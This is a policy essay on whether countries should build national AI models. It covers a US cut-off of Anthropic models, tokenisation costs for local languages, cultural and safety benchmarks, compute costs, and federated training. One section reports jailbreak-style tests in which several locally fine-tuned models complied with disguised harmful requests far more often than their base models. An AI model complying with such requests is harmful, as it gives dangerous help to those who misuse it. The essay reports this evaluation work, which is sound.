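The episode is a very clear example of the risk that supporters of national models warn about. University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* says, "If you rent your AI from abroad, someone else holds the off switch". *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #3*, from Information Matters, argues that the quick reversal only confirms that the switch works and that Washington can use it again. Both points are sound. Before June, a sceptic could say that the United States would never cut off its allies, or at least not without warning.

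The harm, however, was small. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so hardly any hospitals or banks can have come to depend on it. Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors kept working. Most hospitals and banks that lost Fable 5 would have lost only an improvement and gone back to the model they had used the week before, although Information Matters describes them as "standing on Claude" and losing the service. The controls lasted less than three weeks, but foreign customers had no say in that, so it is weak evidence of how long future controls would last.

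Singapore's government drew a different lesson than most European politicians did. In a parliamentary answer of 7 July, its digital ministry, MDDI (2026), argued that only a small proportion of AI demand needs frontier models, and that the country should keep access to several providers. Having several providers would have worked well in June, when a customer could move from Fable 5 to GPT-5.5. It would work less well against a broader order, because OpenAI and Anthropic are both subject to the US government, which had restricted the newest models of both by the end of that month. At least one alternative needs to be outside American control, or to run from weights the customer already holds.

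Contracts offer less protection. They can secure notice or compensation when a supplier chooses to withdraw a model, but Anthropic did not choose to withdraw its models, and no promise to a British customer could have overridden Lutnick's letter. A guaranteed fallback to an older model would have helped in June only because the order named two models.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya writes in *Who pulls the plug?* that no British model competes with Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and that the gap will not close quickly. Lord Tarassenko's model would have cost millions without closing it. A backup does not have to match the model it replaces, though. If Singapore is right about demand, a modest national model would keep most services running, but so would a downloaded foreign model, for far less money. Lord Tarassenko rules out Chinese open models, which leaves American and French ones.

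What happened in June is therefore a good reason to keep a tested backup on domestic machines, but a much weaker reason to train a model from scratch. The case for training would be stronger if developers stopped publishing good open weights.

Cyber-defence agencies have a harder problem because they may need the best available model to find flaws before attackers do. The order also cut off ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports. No European model could replace Mythos 5, so Brussels had to negotiate with the White House.

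## Do national models serve their own people better, and are they as safe?

In most tests so far, the best foreign models have done better than national models, even on questions about the home country, and several national models have been easier to misuse. Apart from protection against cut-offs, which are rare, supporters promise that national models will handle the country's language well and give answers that fit how people live there. This is plausible because the leading models learned mainly from English.

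### What a mostly English model lacks

English made up roughly 92 to 95 per cent of the training text for GPT-3 and Llama 3, according to *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025). A model trained on little Thai writes worse Thai. The handicap is smaller than you would expect from those percentages, because much of what a model learns from English, such as arithmetic, carries over to other languages.

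The tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, adds a disadvantage for languages that are scarce in the text used to build it. Before training the model, a developer typically builds the tokeniser by starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging the most common adjacent pair in a sample of text. Common English words end up as one token each. An Amharic character takes three bytes to store, against one for an English letter, and if the sample contained little Amharic, many of those bytes stay separate tokens.

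The tokenisation premium is the number of tokens a text needs in one language divided by the number it needs in English. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) measured it on 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which has the same content in every language. With o200k, a tokeniser OpenAI released in 2024, the premium was 1.53 for Hindi, 2.31 for Tamil and 6.76 for Amharic.

Suppose a sentence is 40 tokens long in English and the supplier charges $2.50 per million input tokens, the GPT-4o price that *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) uses in its cost formula.

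| Language | Premium | Tokens in the sentence | Cost of a million such sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 40 | $100 |
| Hindi | 1.53 | 61 | $153 |
| Tamil | 2.31 | 92 | $231 |
| Amharic | 6.76 | 270 | $676 |

Individual sentences will vary around these averages. The extra tokens also use up the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Amharic text that fills a 128,000-token window would take only about 19,000 tokens in English. Answers in Amharic also take longer because a model generates one token at a time.

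A country can often avoid much of this cost by choosing a different foreign model. According to *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, Google's tokeniser uses at most about 3.4 times as many tokens for any script tested as for English, while Mistral's and Nvidia's use about 13 times as many for Khmer. *The African Language Tax* (2026) estimates that a busy Amharic chat service would cost about $1.35 million a year with o200k and $49,500 with Google's Gemma 4, though part of the gap comes from different prices per token.

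Locally built tokenisers do seem to need fewer tokens for the local language. Câmara found that Chinese needs fewer tokens than English with DeepSeek's and Qwen's tokenisers, and that Portuguese needs only 0.64 times as many as English with the tokeniser from Tucano, a Brazilian model. The Tucano ratio overstates its efficiency in Portuguese, because a vocabulary built from Portuguese also splits English into more tokens, which lowers the ratio. Absolute counts are a fairer comparison. In *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026), the same French texts came to 122,000 tokens with the tokeniser of Anthropic's Claude 5 models and 71,000 with Mistral's.

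This benefit goes mainly to countries that train from scratch. A model fine-tuned from Llama normally keeps Llama's tokeniser, since replacing it means retraining the layer that reads the tokens.

Missing local knowledge is harder to measure, because a model may answer a question about Thailand wrongly only because its Thai is poor. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, tried to separate gaps in knowledge from weakness in the language. They gathered over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mainly from local exams and licence tests, and gave each to the models in the original language and in English. They also used GPT-5.5 to sort the questions by how local they were. The answer to a physics question is the same everywhere, and English reference works cover a country's major historical events, but the name of a folk instrument may appear only in local sources.

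Every model did worse on facts from local sources than on well-documented facts about a region. The four commercial models dropped by an average of 14.5 points. But Gemini 3.5 Flash still got 75 per cent of the most local questions right in the original language, against 63 per cent in English. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) found a similar pattern in about 80 models. They were more proficient in English, but almost all had better access to cultural knowledge in the local language. The big American developers have evidently collected a lot of local text, so a country does not need its own model just to have one with local knowledge.

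### Ten models in six countries

Chae and colleagues, at Seoul National University, tested whether home-grown models understand their own countries best. They tested each of ten models from 2024 in the main languages of the United States, France, China, South Korea, Thailand and Norway. Their broad definition of a sovereign model includes commercial ones such as Mistral and Qwen, and they used GPT-4o and Llama 3 as the American baseline.

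The models first answered 787 multiple-choice questions, mostly from naturalisation tests, school exams and civil-service exams. The table shows the percentage each model got right in the home language. The last column shows the best foreign model in the same size group, excluding GPT-4o.

| Country | Home model | GPT-4o | Best other foreign model |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Qwen2-72B, 85.3 | 81.7 | Mistral-123B, 67.9 |
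| France | Mistral-123B, 95.2 | 98.1 | Qwen2-72B and HyperCLOVA X, 90.5 |
| South Korea | HyperCLOVA X, 71.7 | 87.6 | Mistral-123B, 57.2 |
| Thailand | Typhoon-Llama3-8B, 45.8 | 72.7 | Qwen2-7B, 47.6 |
| Norway | Nordic-Llama3-8B, 61.4 | 95.1 | Llama3-8B, 62.4 |

Only the Chinese model outscored GPT-4o in its home language. Naver's HyperCLOVA X scored 16 points below GPT-4o but 14 points above Mistral's largest model, so training on Korean text probably helped. A later Korean model, LG's Exaone 3.5, has 32 billion weights and scored 75 per cent in Korean, slightly higher than a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

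The Thai and Nordic models did much worse. A Thai company and a Swedish institute had each trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 further on local text. Both models scored about one point lower in their home language than the original Llama.

The ten models averaged 77 per cent in their home languages and 65 per cent in the others. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.108), but the test is weak because it has only ten home-language scores and the questions were not equally hard in every language. Comparing models within one language, as the table does, is more informative.

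Fifteen native speakers then rated the models' writing from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had produced it. The models answered questions about local customs and continued an excerpt from a famous national novel. For cultural fit in the Norwegian answers, GPT-4o got 5.0 and the Nordic model 1.8. Thai raters gave GPT-4o 4.0 and Typhoon 3.0. Qwen lost its home advantage, scoring 3.8 to GPT-4o's 4.2. Korean raters preferred GPT-4o's answers about customs (4.8 to 4.3) but HyperCLOVA X's continuation of a Korean novel (4.7 to 4.3).

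Some errors were basic. For example, both Korean models advised a visitor to wear traditional dress to a Korean wedding, where guests normally wear ordinary formal or casual clothes. With only two or three raters per country, a half-point difference means little, but the Norwegian gap is too large to dismiss.

### Comparisons from 2026

The models in that study are now old, and both sides have improved. On Romanou and colleagues' questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 79.7 per cent across all languages, GPT-5.5 scored 77.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 74.5. Google's Gemma 4, which a government can download, scored 67.3. The larger Apertus model scored 38.5, and random guessing would score 25.

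The Apertus score is an average over 91 languages, so it is a poor measure of how well the model serves the Swiss. The larger version also did barely better than the small one, which may mean Apertus had trouble giving its answers in the required format. Still, several of these researchers work at EPFL, which helped build Apertus, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad. The Decoder's *Swiss AI Initiative introduces Apertus as a fully open language model* also reports that Apertus usually scored below Llama 3.3 on knowledge and reasoning.

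*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested tact as well as knowledge. It used ordinary requests in which the user is unknowingly about to break a local taboo, such as giving chrysanthemums as a thank-you present in France, where they signify death. A model scored only if it pointed out the problem. The benchmark included 100 such scenarios for each of ten countries. It separately measured how often each model complied with disguised harmful requests that native speakers had helped adapt to the country.

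| Model | Taboos pointed out, per cent | Harmful requests that succeeded, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.1 | 43.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.7 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.4 | 47.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 60.4 | 18.1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 13.8 | 98.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.5 | 92.0 |

Choi and colleagues also tested 27 local models, each in its own country. These included India's Sarvam and Param2, SK Telecom's A.X K1 and Indonesia's Sahabat-AI. Most pointed out fewer than 15 per cent of the taboos, and several pointed out none. Some of the large local models did badly too. The model from Mistral, a French company, pointed out 11 per cent of the French taboos, while Claude Opus 4.6 pointed out 72 per cent.

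A model with the relevant knowledge might still score badly here because it concentrates on the task and doesn't mention the side issue. When Choi and colleagues asked the ten global models about the same customs more directly, recognition rose from 50 to 83 per cent. The local models may therefore have more cultural knowledge than these scores suggest, but it doesn't help a user who is about to buy the wrong flowers unless the model mentions it.

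### Resistance to misuse

Chae and colleagues tested nine models with 750 adversarial prompts, all variations on ten harmful requests. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 gave harmful output in 15.6 per cent of cases. Two models built from it had higher rates, 34.0 per cent for Typhoon and 70.8 per cent for the Nordic model. Korea's Exaone 3 gave harmful output in 36.5 per cent of cases and the small Mistral model in 73.6 per cent. The Nordic model also gave harmful output for five of the ten requests in their plain form, while the original Llama gave none.

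These percentages are based on only ten requests, but the comparison with Llama is still worrying. A developer can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training while teaching it a language. National projects are particularly at risk because so many of them adapt someone else's model. Training from scratch isn't necessarily better, because they would then have to do all the safety training themselves.

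The 2026 results show that a developer's size and nationality are poor guides to how safe its models are. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 complied with far fewer of the harmful requests than GPT-5.4 did, while Mistral's and Meta's open-weight models complied with almost all of them. A government that picks a base model for its licence or country of origin could start with very little protection against such requests.

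Some local models looked safe on this measure, but a low rate can be misleading. CroissantLLM, a French model, complied with only 8 per cent of the requests, but it also scored close to chance on a general knowledge test. Choi and colleagues found that four of seven local models that complied with less than 35 per cent of requests gave irrelevant or incoherent replies more often than they refused. Such a model could become more dangerous if its developers improve its language skills without adding safety training. Other local models did refuse properly, so a government should ask for the refusal rate as well as the rate of harmful answers.

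### Can a country train its values into a model?

The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, wants countries to train a shared model together and then adapt it to their own priorities. Its *Project Tapestry* tested one way of giving a model local values, which was to pretrain it further on culturally grounded text. The coalition reported in September 2026 that this changed how the model answered surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use.

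A model trained on text from a country where most people think adult children should defer to their parents may agree with that view more strongly in a survey than it did before the training. But if a user asks for help with a letter turning down the family business, the model may write much the same letter as before. A ministry that relied on the survey would think the training had worked.

The AI Alliance hopes to offer countries this kind of adaptation, so it had little reason to publicise the failure. The result is early, though, and more text or a different kind of training might work better. Fine-tuning on examples of good answers, for instance, acts on behaviour more directly. The Apertus team tried something like this for sensitive topics. The Decoder reports that the team wrote a "Swiss AI Charter" based on constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building, and used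 another language model to check Apertus's answers against it. This check measures how well the answers fit the charter, not whether Swiss users would notice a difference.

Asking in another language can also change a model's answers. *CRaFT* tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Fanar, an Arabic model from Qatar, on 50 World Values Survey questions in Arabic, Bengali and Spanish. GPT-4o adapted more to the language but was less consistent, while Fanar's reasoning was stable and rather rigid. It is unclear which a government should want, since a Qatari ministry might like answers that stay the same in every language, while Bengali-speaking residents of Qatar might prefer answers that adapt to them.

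### Political outlook and censorship

Models differ politically by country of origin. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl and colleagues (2024) had a range of models describe about 4,000 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, and measured how favourable each description was. Models from different regions differed in how favourably they described the same people, and a single model's descriptions also varied with the language. American models differed among themselves on progressive values.

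The paper's title slightly overstates the evidence. A Chinese company's model may favour certain politicians because the company wanted it to or because Chinese text on the web is slanted towards them, and the descriptions alone are not enough to tell which. The effect is much the same either way for a country choosing a supplier. More varied training text would help with an accidental slant, but a deliberate one would last as long as the developer wanted it.

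Censorship in Chinese models looks more deliberate. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 political questions to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's model refused about a third of them, while the American GPT and Llama models refused fewer than 3 per cent. The Chinese models also censored more than the American ones when the questions were in English, which is hard to explain by Chinese training text alone. The US testing centre CAISI reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models. This is consistent with Pan and Xu's findings, though CAISI belongs to a rival government, so its choice of narratives deserves some suspicion.

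A country that builds on Chinese open-weight models can undo some of this. In 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had fine-tuned to answer questions on topics that China censors. Refusals are easy to find and train away, but a slanted account of a border dispute is harder to catch because it reads like any other answer.

When a country controls its own model, its government replaces a foreign one as the influence on the model's answers. A less liberal government could use that influence to remove its opponents from the answers. Letting outsiders inspect the training data and the rules for sensitive topics, as Apertus does, protects citizens better than just having a local developer.

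### Confidential translation in Ticino

The canton of Ticino had a more modest need, which was to translate between Italian, German, French and several other languages. Its officials may use online tools such as DeepL, but must first remove any confidential details by hand. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes how a local company, Artificialy, fine-tuned the smaller Apertus model, which has 8 billion weights, to run in the canton's own data centre.

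In Artificialy's tests, this model scored 90 per cent before fine-tuning and 94 per cent after. The larger Apertus scored 92 per cent and Meta's Llama Scout 91.4 per cent, apparently without the same tuning. The canton planned to start with a trial by about 100 employees who translate every day.

CNAS presents this as a case of giving up some capability in return for domestic control. The loss may be small, because translation is a narrow task and fine-tuning closed a gap that would matter much more in scientific research, for example. But the reported scores come from the supplier and include neither DeepL nor a frontier model. They show that Apertus was good enough for the canton to try, but they don't show how much quality the canton gave up.

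The canton could have kept its documents just as private without a Swiss model, by running Mixtral in its own data centre. Artificialy's translation tool had previously used Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. Apertus added openness about the training data. Rudi Belotti, who heads systems and user support at the canton's computing centre, said this was an important reason for the switch, because a public administration should use ethical software. A government with the same concern could use any fully open model, whichever country it came from.

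National models have therefore most clearly met the need for language, though only in some cases. Korean and Chinese developers with plenty of local text have built models that beat foreign ones of similar size, and a home-built tokeniser can make a model cheaper to use in the local language. For local facts and customs, the leading American models are usually the better choice, even in countries that have built their own. Nobody has yet shown that a national model reflects its people's values in everyday use, though its developer can control what it says on a few disputed subjects. A ministry that mainly wants to keep its documents private should start by testing open-weight models on its own machines, including the safety tests that several national developers seem to have neglected.

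## Can a smaller country reach the frontier, alone or with others?

A smaller country probably can't reach the frontier alone, or at least can't stay there for long. Many countries could pay for the final training run of a leading model, but the experiments and people behind that run cost far more, and the bill grows every year. Several governments could fund a laboratory together, though nobody has built one yet. Many countries could also train a shared model on their own machines, an approach that is still in early trials.

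### How much computation a model takes

Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. A common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

During training, the computer performs about six operations per weight for each token. Predicting the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

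Apertus has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the short formula gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Hernández-Cano and colleagues calculated a more detailed estimate of 6.74 × 10²⁴. The short formula's result is about 7 per cent lower because it leaves out some of the computation, such as comparing each token with the ones before it.

Some models use only part of their weights for each token, and only that part counts toward the computation needed for training. SK Telecom's A.X K1 has 519 billion weights but uses 33 billion for each token. Training it on about 10 trillion tokens therefore took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the figure for Apertus, although A.X K1 has about seven times as many weights in total.

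Leading companies usually keep their training compute secret, but on 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed a rough figure. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that this figure includes the training that follows pretraining. A reply there points out that the largest models, Fable and Mythos, may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. The highest outside estimate by the research group Epoch AI is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Our World in Data.

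| Training run | Operations | Multiple of Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom's A.X K1 | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 0.3 |
| Apertus | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 10²⁶ | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Epoch AI's estimate) | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 140 |

The compute behind notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, a 15-fold gap is a little under two years of growth, and a 140-fold gap is nearly three and a half. Apertus is a year older than Astra, which explains part of the difference. The Astra estimate may also be too high, since Anthropic says outsiders have generally overestimated its compute.

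Switzerland could reach 10²⁶ operations with machines it already has. The Apertus team thinks it could repeat its training run in about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs. At that pace, all 10,752 GPUs of Alps, the national supercomputer, would take about 17 months to get to 10²⁶, and nobody else could use them during that time. Switzerland could also rent GPUs for around $180 million, about half the budget of South Korea's model contest. This estimate scales up from the roughly 6 million GPU-hours Apertus took and assumes a price of $2 per GPU-hour.

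### Why matching the run would not match the model

A country that used 10²⁶ operations to train a model would still not have one like Claude, because it would not know how Anthropic uses that computation. Some evidence for this comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability, as Radar Digital reports. OpenAI's o3 had a worse loss than GPT-4.5 but scored higher, at 149 compared with 137.

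Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. Anthropic ran the tests under varying settings, so a three-point gap means little, but the settings can't easily explain the gap between o3 and GPT-4.5. Reinforcement learning also requires chips, along with a large supply of good tasks, reliable ways to grade them, and people who know what tends to go wrong.

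Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, believes the company trains more efficiently than its rivals, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He used this claim to argue for a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which would bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation. Apertus would still fall below that lower threshold.

South Korea's contest also suggests that skill can do a lot to make up for a small team, since Motif, with fewer than 30 people, built a stronger model than SK Telecom did. Newer models have come out since August, so Motif has probably slipped from tenth place in the world.

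Skilled people still need chips to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this, in which

rate of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45

If a country hired as many researchers as Anthropic, all equally good, but had a tenth of the computing for experiments, its methods would improve at about 35 per cent of Anthropic's rate (0.1^0.45). With a hundredth of the computing, the rate would be about 13 per cent. The exponents are rough guesses, so the percentages are only illustrative. Research labour also includes the work of AI agents, which gives the leaders a further advantage because they have the best agents.

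Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. South Korea's entire $3.5 billion frontier programme would cover about a month of that. The comparison is slightly unfair because Anthropic's total includes the cost of serving its customers. But with spending growing fourfold a year, a government that matched one year's budget could cover about three months of the next.

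The Tony Blair Institute estimates that all countries outside the United States and China host 10 per cent of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world had the equivalent of about 16 million Nvidia H100 chips in operation at the end of 2025, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million. If both sources are right, the other countries combined host about 1.6 million, roughly as many as one leading American laboratory uses. In principle, that is enough for a serious attempt at a frontier model, but these countries would have to take most of the chips away from banks, universities and cloud customers.

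China shows that a country short of chips can still get close to the frontier. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI. Yet Chinese companies have stayed much closer to the American leaders than companies from any other country have. Other countries would find this hard to copy, because China also has a large home market and far more AI researchers than a country like Switzerland.

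### Is second place worth having?

On the weekend of the June cut-off, Anton Leicht, a policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote *The Moonshot* (2026), an essay about what real independence would take. He assumes that the best AI systems give their owners a decisive economic and military lead, and that the United States cannot credibly promise to keep sharing its own. If both are true, he argues, a country needs a frontier model, and a cheaper project is "sovereignty theatre".

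Most of the cheaper projects aim to be what Leicht calls a fast follower, a developer that stays some months behind the leaders. He thinks this fails whether or not Washington restricts access to the best models. If it does, the country with the second-best model is still vulnerable to whoever has the best. The follower would also fall further behind, because it could no longer study the leading models or train on their outputs. If Washington doesn't restrict access, the country can import a better model than its own follower produces, for much less money.

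The dilemma leaves out the cases in between, such as June, when foreign customers lost two new models for less than three weeks and kept all the others. A later order might cover every model from American companies but still leave chips and older open weights available. In such cases, the value of a follower depends on how much better it is than the best model the country would have left. The difference is small now because so many good open-weight models are available, but it would be large if developers stopped publishing them.

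How useful a follower is also depends on what a government fears. An intelligence agency defending its networks against a better model may find a follower nearly useless, but a ministry that fears losing its document system can manage with one. Leicht's first assumption fits the agency much better than the ministry. He accepts that followers have some uses, including weakening the bargaining position of American companies, and would encourage them through ordinary economic policy.

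Leicht has a better argument about speed. AI agents already write and run much of the code in a leading laboratory, and Anthropic has limited the use of its most advanced models for building rival frontier models. A follower with weaker agents would do its research more slowly, and the gap would grow. The record of Chinese developers so far is some evidence against this, but they have had American models to learn from, and nobody knows how they would do without those models.

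The main alternative is to secure access to American models, which Leicht himself calls the "best shot" for most countries. These countries would offer the United States things it needs, such as investment, electricity or chip-making equipment, until cutting them off would hurt the United States too much. But no agreement reliably binds a president who acts within hours. A country with something to withhold is in a better position, such as the Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, or South Korea, whose companies make much of the memory. Most countries have no such leverage and would have to rely on several suppliers, as Singapore does.

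A smaller country could also build small specialised models. Michitaka Tsuda of IPA, a Japanese government agency, argued at a workshop in Paris in May 2026 that much of the world's most valuable data is held inside organisations, where nobody can simply collect it for training. A country with good factory or hospital records could use them to build a model that a leading laboratory cannot. This is the hope behind Japan's Noetra. Such a model need not be large, as the canton of Ticino found with translation, but it cannot replace a general model if the country loses access to one. A foreign open-weight model fine-tuned on the same records may also perform better.

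AI Alliance's *A report from the first Project Tapestry planning workshop in Paris* reaches a conclusion close to Leicht's for a different reason. If a national model is much worse than the leading ones, people won't use it, and the country will depend on foreign models anyway. This is probably true of the general public, who can switch to ChatGPT in seconds. It is less true of officials who aren't allowed to put confidential files into a foreign service, since for them a mediocre model is better than none.

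Leicht's argument therefore gives most governments a good reason not to spend billions on a general model that is a year behind. The argument doesn't apply to cheap backups and specialised models, which would be compatible with the access deals he prefers.

### A laboratory for $500 billion

Leicht also outlined a serious attempt, with a budget of $500 billion over four years. He thinks no single middle power could afford it, so he proposes a coalition that would begin with the EU, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later, though he doubts they would risk their security ties with Washington to do so.

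| Item | Cost, $ billion |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in secure data centres | 275–300 |
| Keeping voters and industry on side, for example with energy subsidies | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies, such as Mistral | 25 |
| Rented chips and existing public supercomputers, to start work sooner | 25 |
| Electricity and the grid | 13 |
| Foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | 3 |

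The laboratory would work like a private company, with a founding group of about seven people and 3,000 technical staff, many of them from American laboratories. Those recruits would bring their former employers' methods with them, which Leicht describes as a fairly legal kind of industrial espionage. Each government would appoint a senior official to deal with the laboratory, but these officials would have no say in its technical work. The governments would own the shares, as they once did with Airbus, and any that withdrew early would lose its stake. Leicht expects a first model some months behind the leaders soon after the chips arrive, and a frontier model about two years after launch.

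Some of his numbers are loose. He budgets about $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million each a year, but those salaries would total less than $5 billion over four years. He also says he is no expert on chips and could be far off. His estimates still give a useful sense of scale. The data centres would draw 5–6 gigawatts, so an hour at full power would use about as much electricity as Apertus's entire pretraining run (about 5 gigawatt-hours).

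Anthropic's disclosure makes the chip order look enormous. If each of the 3 million chips performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, together they would perform 10²⁶ in about nine hours. Nearly all of the chips would be used for experiments, running agents and later training much larger models. By the formula Tadepalli uses, a coalition that bought half as many would save some $140 billion but slow its research by about a quarter. That might defeat the purpose, because a laboratory that starts behind and moves more slowly than its rivals will not catch them.

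The chips are also the weakest point of the plan, because Nvidia sells them and the US government can block the sale. Leicht proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold ASML's machines, raw materials and perhaps memory chips in return. He hopes Nvidia would then lobby for the project, since it needs those supplies and wants more customers. The threat might work, but the coalition could hardly use it twice, so countries that used it to protect a laboratory would have less leverage when negotiating access to American models.

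Leicht doesn't expect governments to do any of this. He offers the plan partly to show how far present policies are from their stated aims, and it does that well. Sergey Lagodinsky suggests pooling computing power among a similar group of countries, which would give researchers more chips but not an organisation to build a model with them.

### Training one model in many places

Federated training is a way to combine several countries' chips without moving their data. A coordinator and the participating sites repeat the same steps.

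1. The coordinator sends every site the same starting weights.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for a while.
3. Each site sends back its new weights and keeps its data.
4. The coordinator averages the weights and sends out the result for the next round.

The method comes from McMahan and colleagues (2017), whom AI Alliance's *The week AI sovereignty became an engineering discipline* credits with formalising it. Sites with more data usually get more influence on the average. If site k has n_k training examples and ends a round with weights w_k, and n is the total number of examples at all sites, the new shared weights are

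w = Σ (n_k / n) × w_k

Suppose a single weight starts at 0.50. Site A has 3,000 documents, and training there moves the weight to 0.70. Site B has 1,000 documents, and training there moves it to 0.30. The average, weighted by number of documents, is ¾ × 0.70 + ¼ × 0.30 = 0.60, and both sites start the next round from 0.60. If A then reaches 0.72 and B reaches 0.44, the new average is 0.65. In a real model, this happens for billions of weights at once.

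Site B never sees A's documents, but it now has a model that has learned from them and is weighted towards A. If A were India and B were Iceland, the weighting would be far more lopsided, and Iceland would probably need to fine-tune the shared model to get decent Icelandic.

Averaging can harm a model because its weights work in combination. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by one weight and then by another. If site A has learned the weights 2 and ½, and site B has learned ½ and 2, both networks return the input unchanged. But the averaged network has the weights 1.25 and 1.25, so it multiplies its input by about 1.56. When sites merge frequently, their weights don't have time to drift this far apart.

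However, frequent merging is slow over ordinary connections. In conventional training, all the GPUs share their results after every batch. When the Apertus team used 4,096 GPUs, a batch of 16.8 million tokens took about six seconds. The weights take up around 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a connection of one gigabit a second would need about 19 minutes to send them to the coordinator and another 19 to bring back the average. The sites would have to train for about 400 batches between merges just to avoid spending more than half their time waiting. Faster connections and compression both help, and a site can continue training while it sends, but merging less often to keep the chips busy still harms the model.

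Unequal hardware causes a related problem. The fastest site's GPUs stand idle if every site waits for the slowest one, but without waiting, the fastest site can finish before it has incorporated much of the others' training.

Private information can still leak abroad even if the training data stays at home. A model can memorise a rare passage, such as a patient's name and diagnosis, and then repeat it in another country. The weights can also reveal information more directly. In many models, each token has its own row of input weights, which changes in a distinctive way only if the token appeared in the training text. A coordinator could work out some of the unusual words in a site's documents by comparing the weights before and after a training round.

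Three techniques offer partial protection for training data. The Apertus team left some tokens out of its training objective so that the model was never trained to reproduce a whole passage. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that this suppressed verbatim recall even of text repeated 128 times in training. This method does not stop a model from revealing a fact in other words. With differential privacy, each site limits how much any one document can change the weights and then adds random noise, which somewhat reduces the model's quality. Secure aggregation uses encryption so that the coordinator sees only the combined result, not what each site sent.

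### Project Tapestry

Through Project Tapestry, the AI Alliance wants to use federated training to build a frontier model that many countries share. The design has a common base model and "sovereign nodes". Each node trains the base model on its own data and can return the change in its weights, which the organisers review and merge. Partners keep the right to make their own versions. Yann LeCun, the French AI researcher, is the scientific adviser. BharatGen, the Indian consortium behind Param2, has made what the AI Alliance calls a strong commitment to anchor the project.

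Christopher Nguyễn, one of the organisers, said in Paris that partners should not be able to lose what they had contributed because someone else changed strategy. A partner with a copy of the base model has that protection. A government that has downloaded Llama is in a similar position, except that the partner also helped train the model.

Partners can choose how much data to share. They could make some of it public and let the consortium train on some without passing it on. They could keep more sensitive data on their own machines and share only the weight updates from training on it, or use it only to train their own version of the model.

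The organisers also want to record every contribution and be able to undo it, which would help if a partner submitted something harmful by accident or on purpose. But AI Alliance lists secure aggregation among the protections it is working on, and secure aggregation hides the individual updates that a reviewer would need to see. For some kinds of data, the project will have to choose between reviewing individual updates and hiding them, or find a way to check an update without reading it.

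Tapestry reported its first results, called Milestone Zero, on 1 September 2026. Four sites took part: BharatGen in India, Monash University in Australia, and others in Sydney and Virginia. They trained and tuned shared models in two trials, exchanging only weights. When the team kept total training constant but halved the number of merges, the result was about a third worse, according to the AI Alliance. A loss would be expected if the copies were drifting apart between merges, but this one is large for a single change in the schedule. Tapestry also says earlier work has shown that federated training can match ordinary training. That may be true with good connections and similar machines, which Tapestry's partners don't have.

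The Indian site had more GPUs and a faster network than the Australian one. It finished its data first, after merging only a couple of updates from its partner, so it gained little from the joint training. A consortium could give slower sites less data, but this would further reduce their influence on the model. When one site lost its connection, though, the others carried on with the latest update they had.

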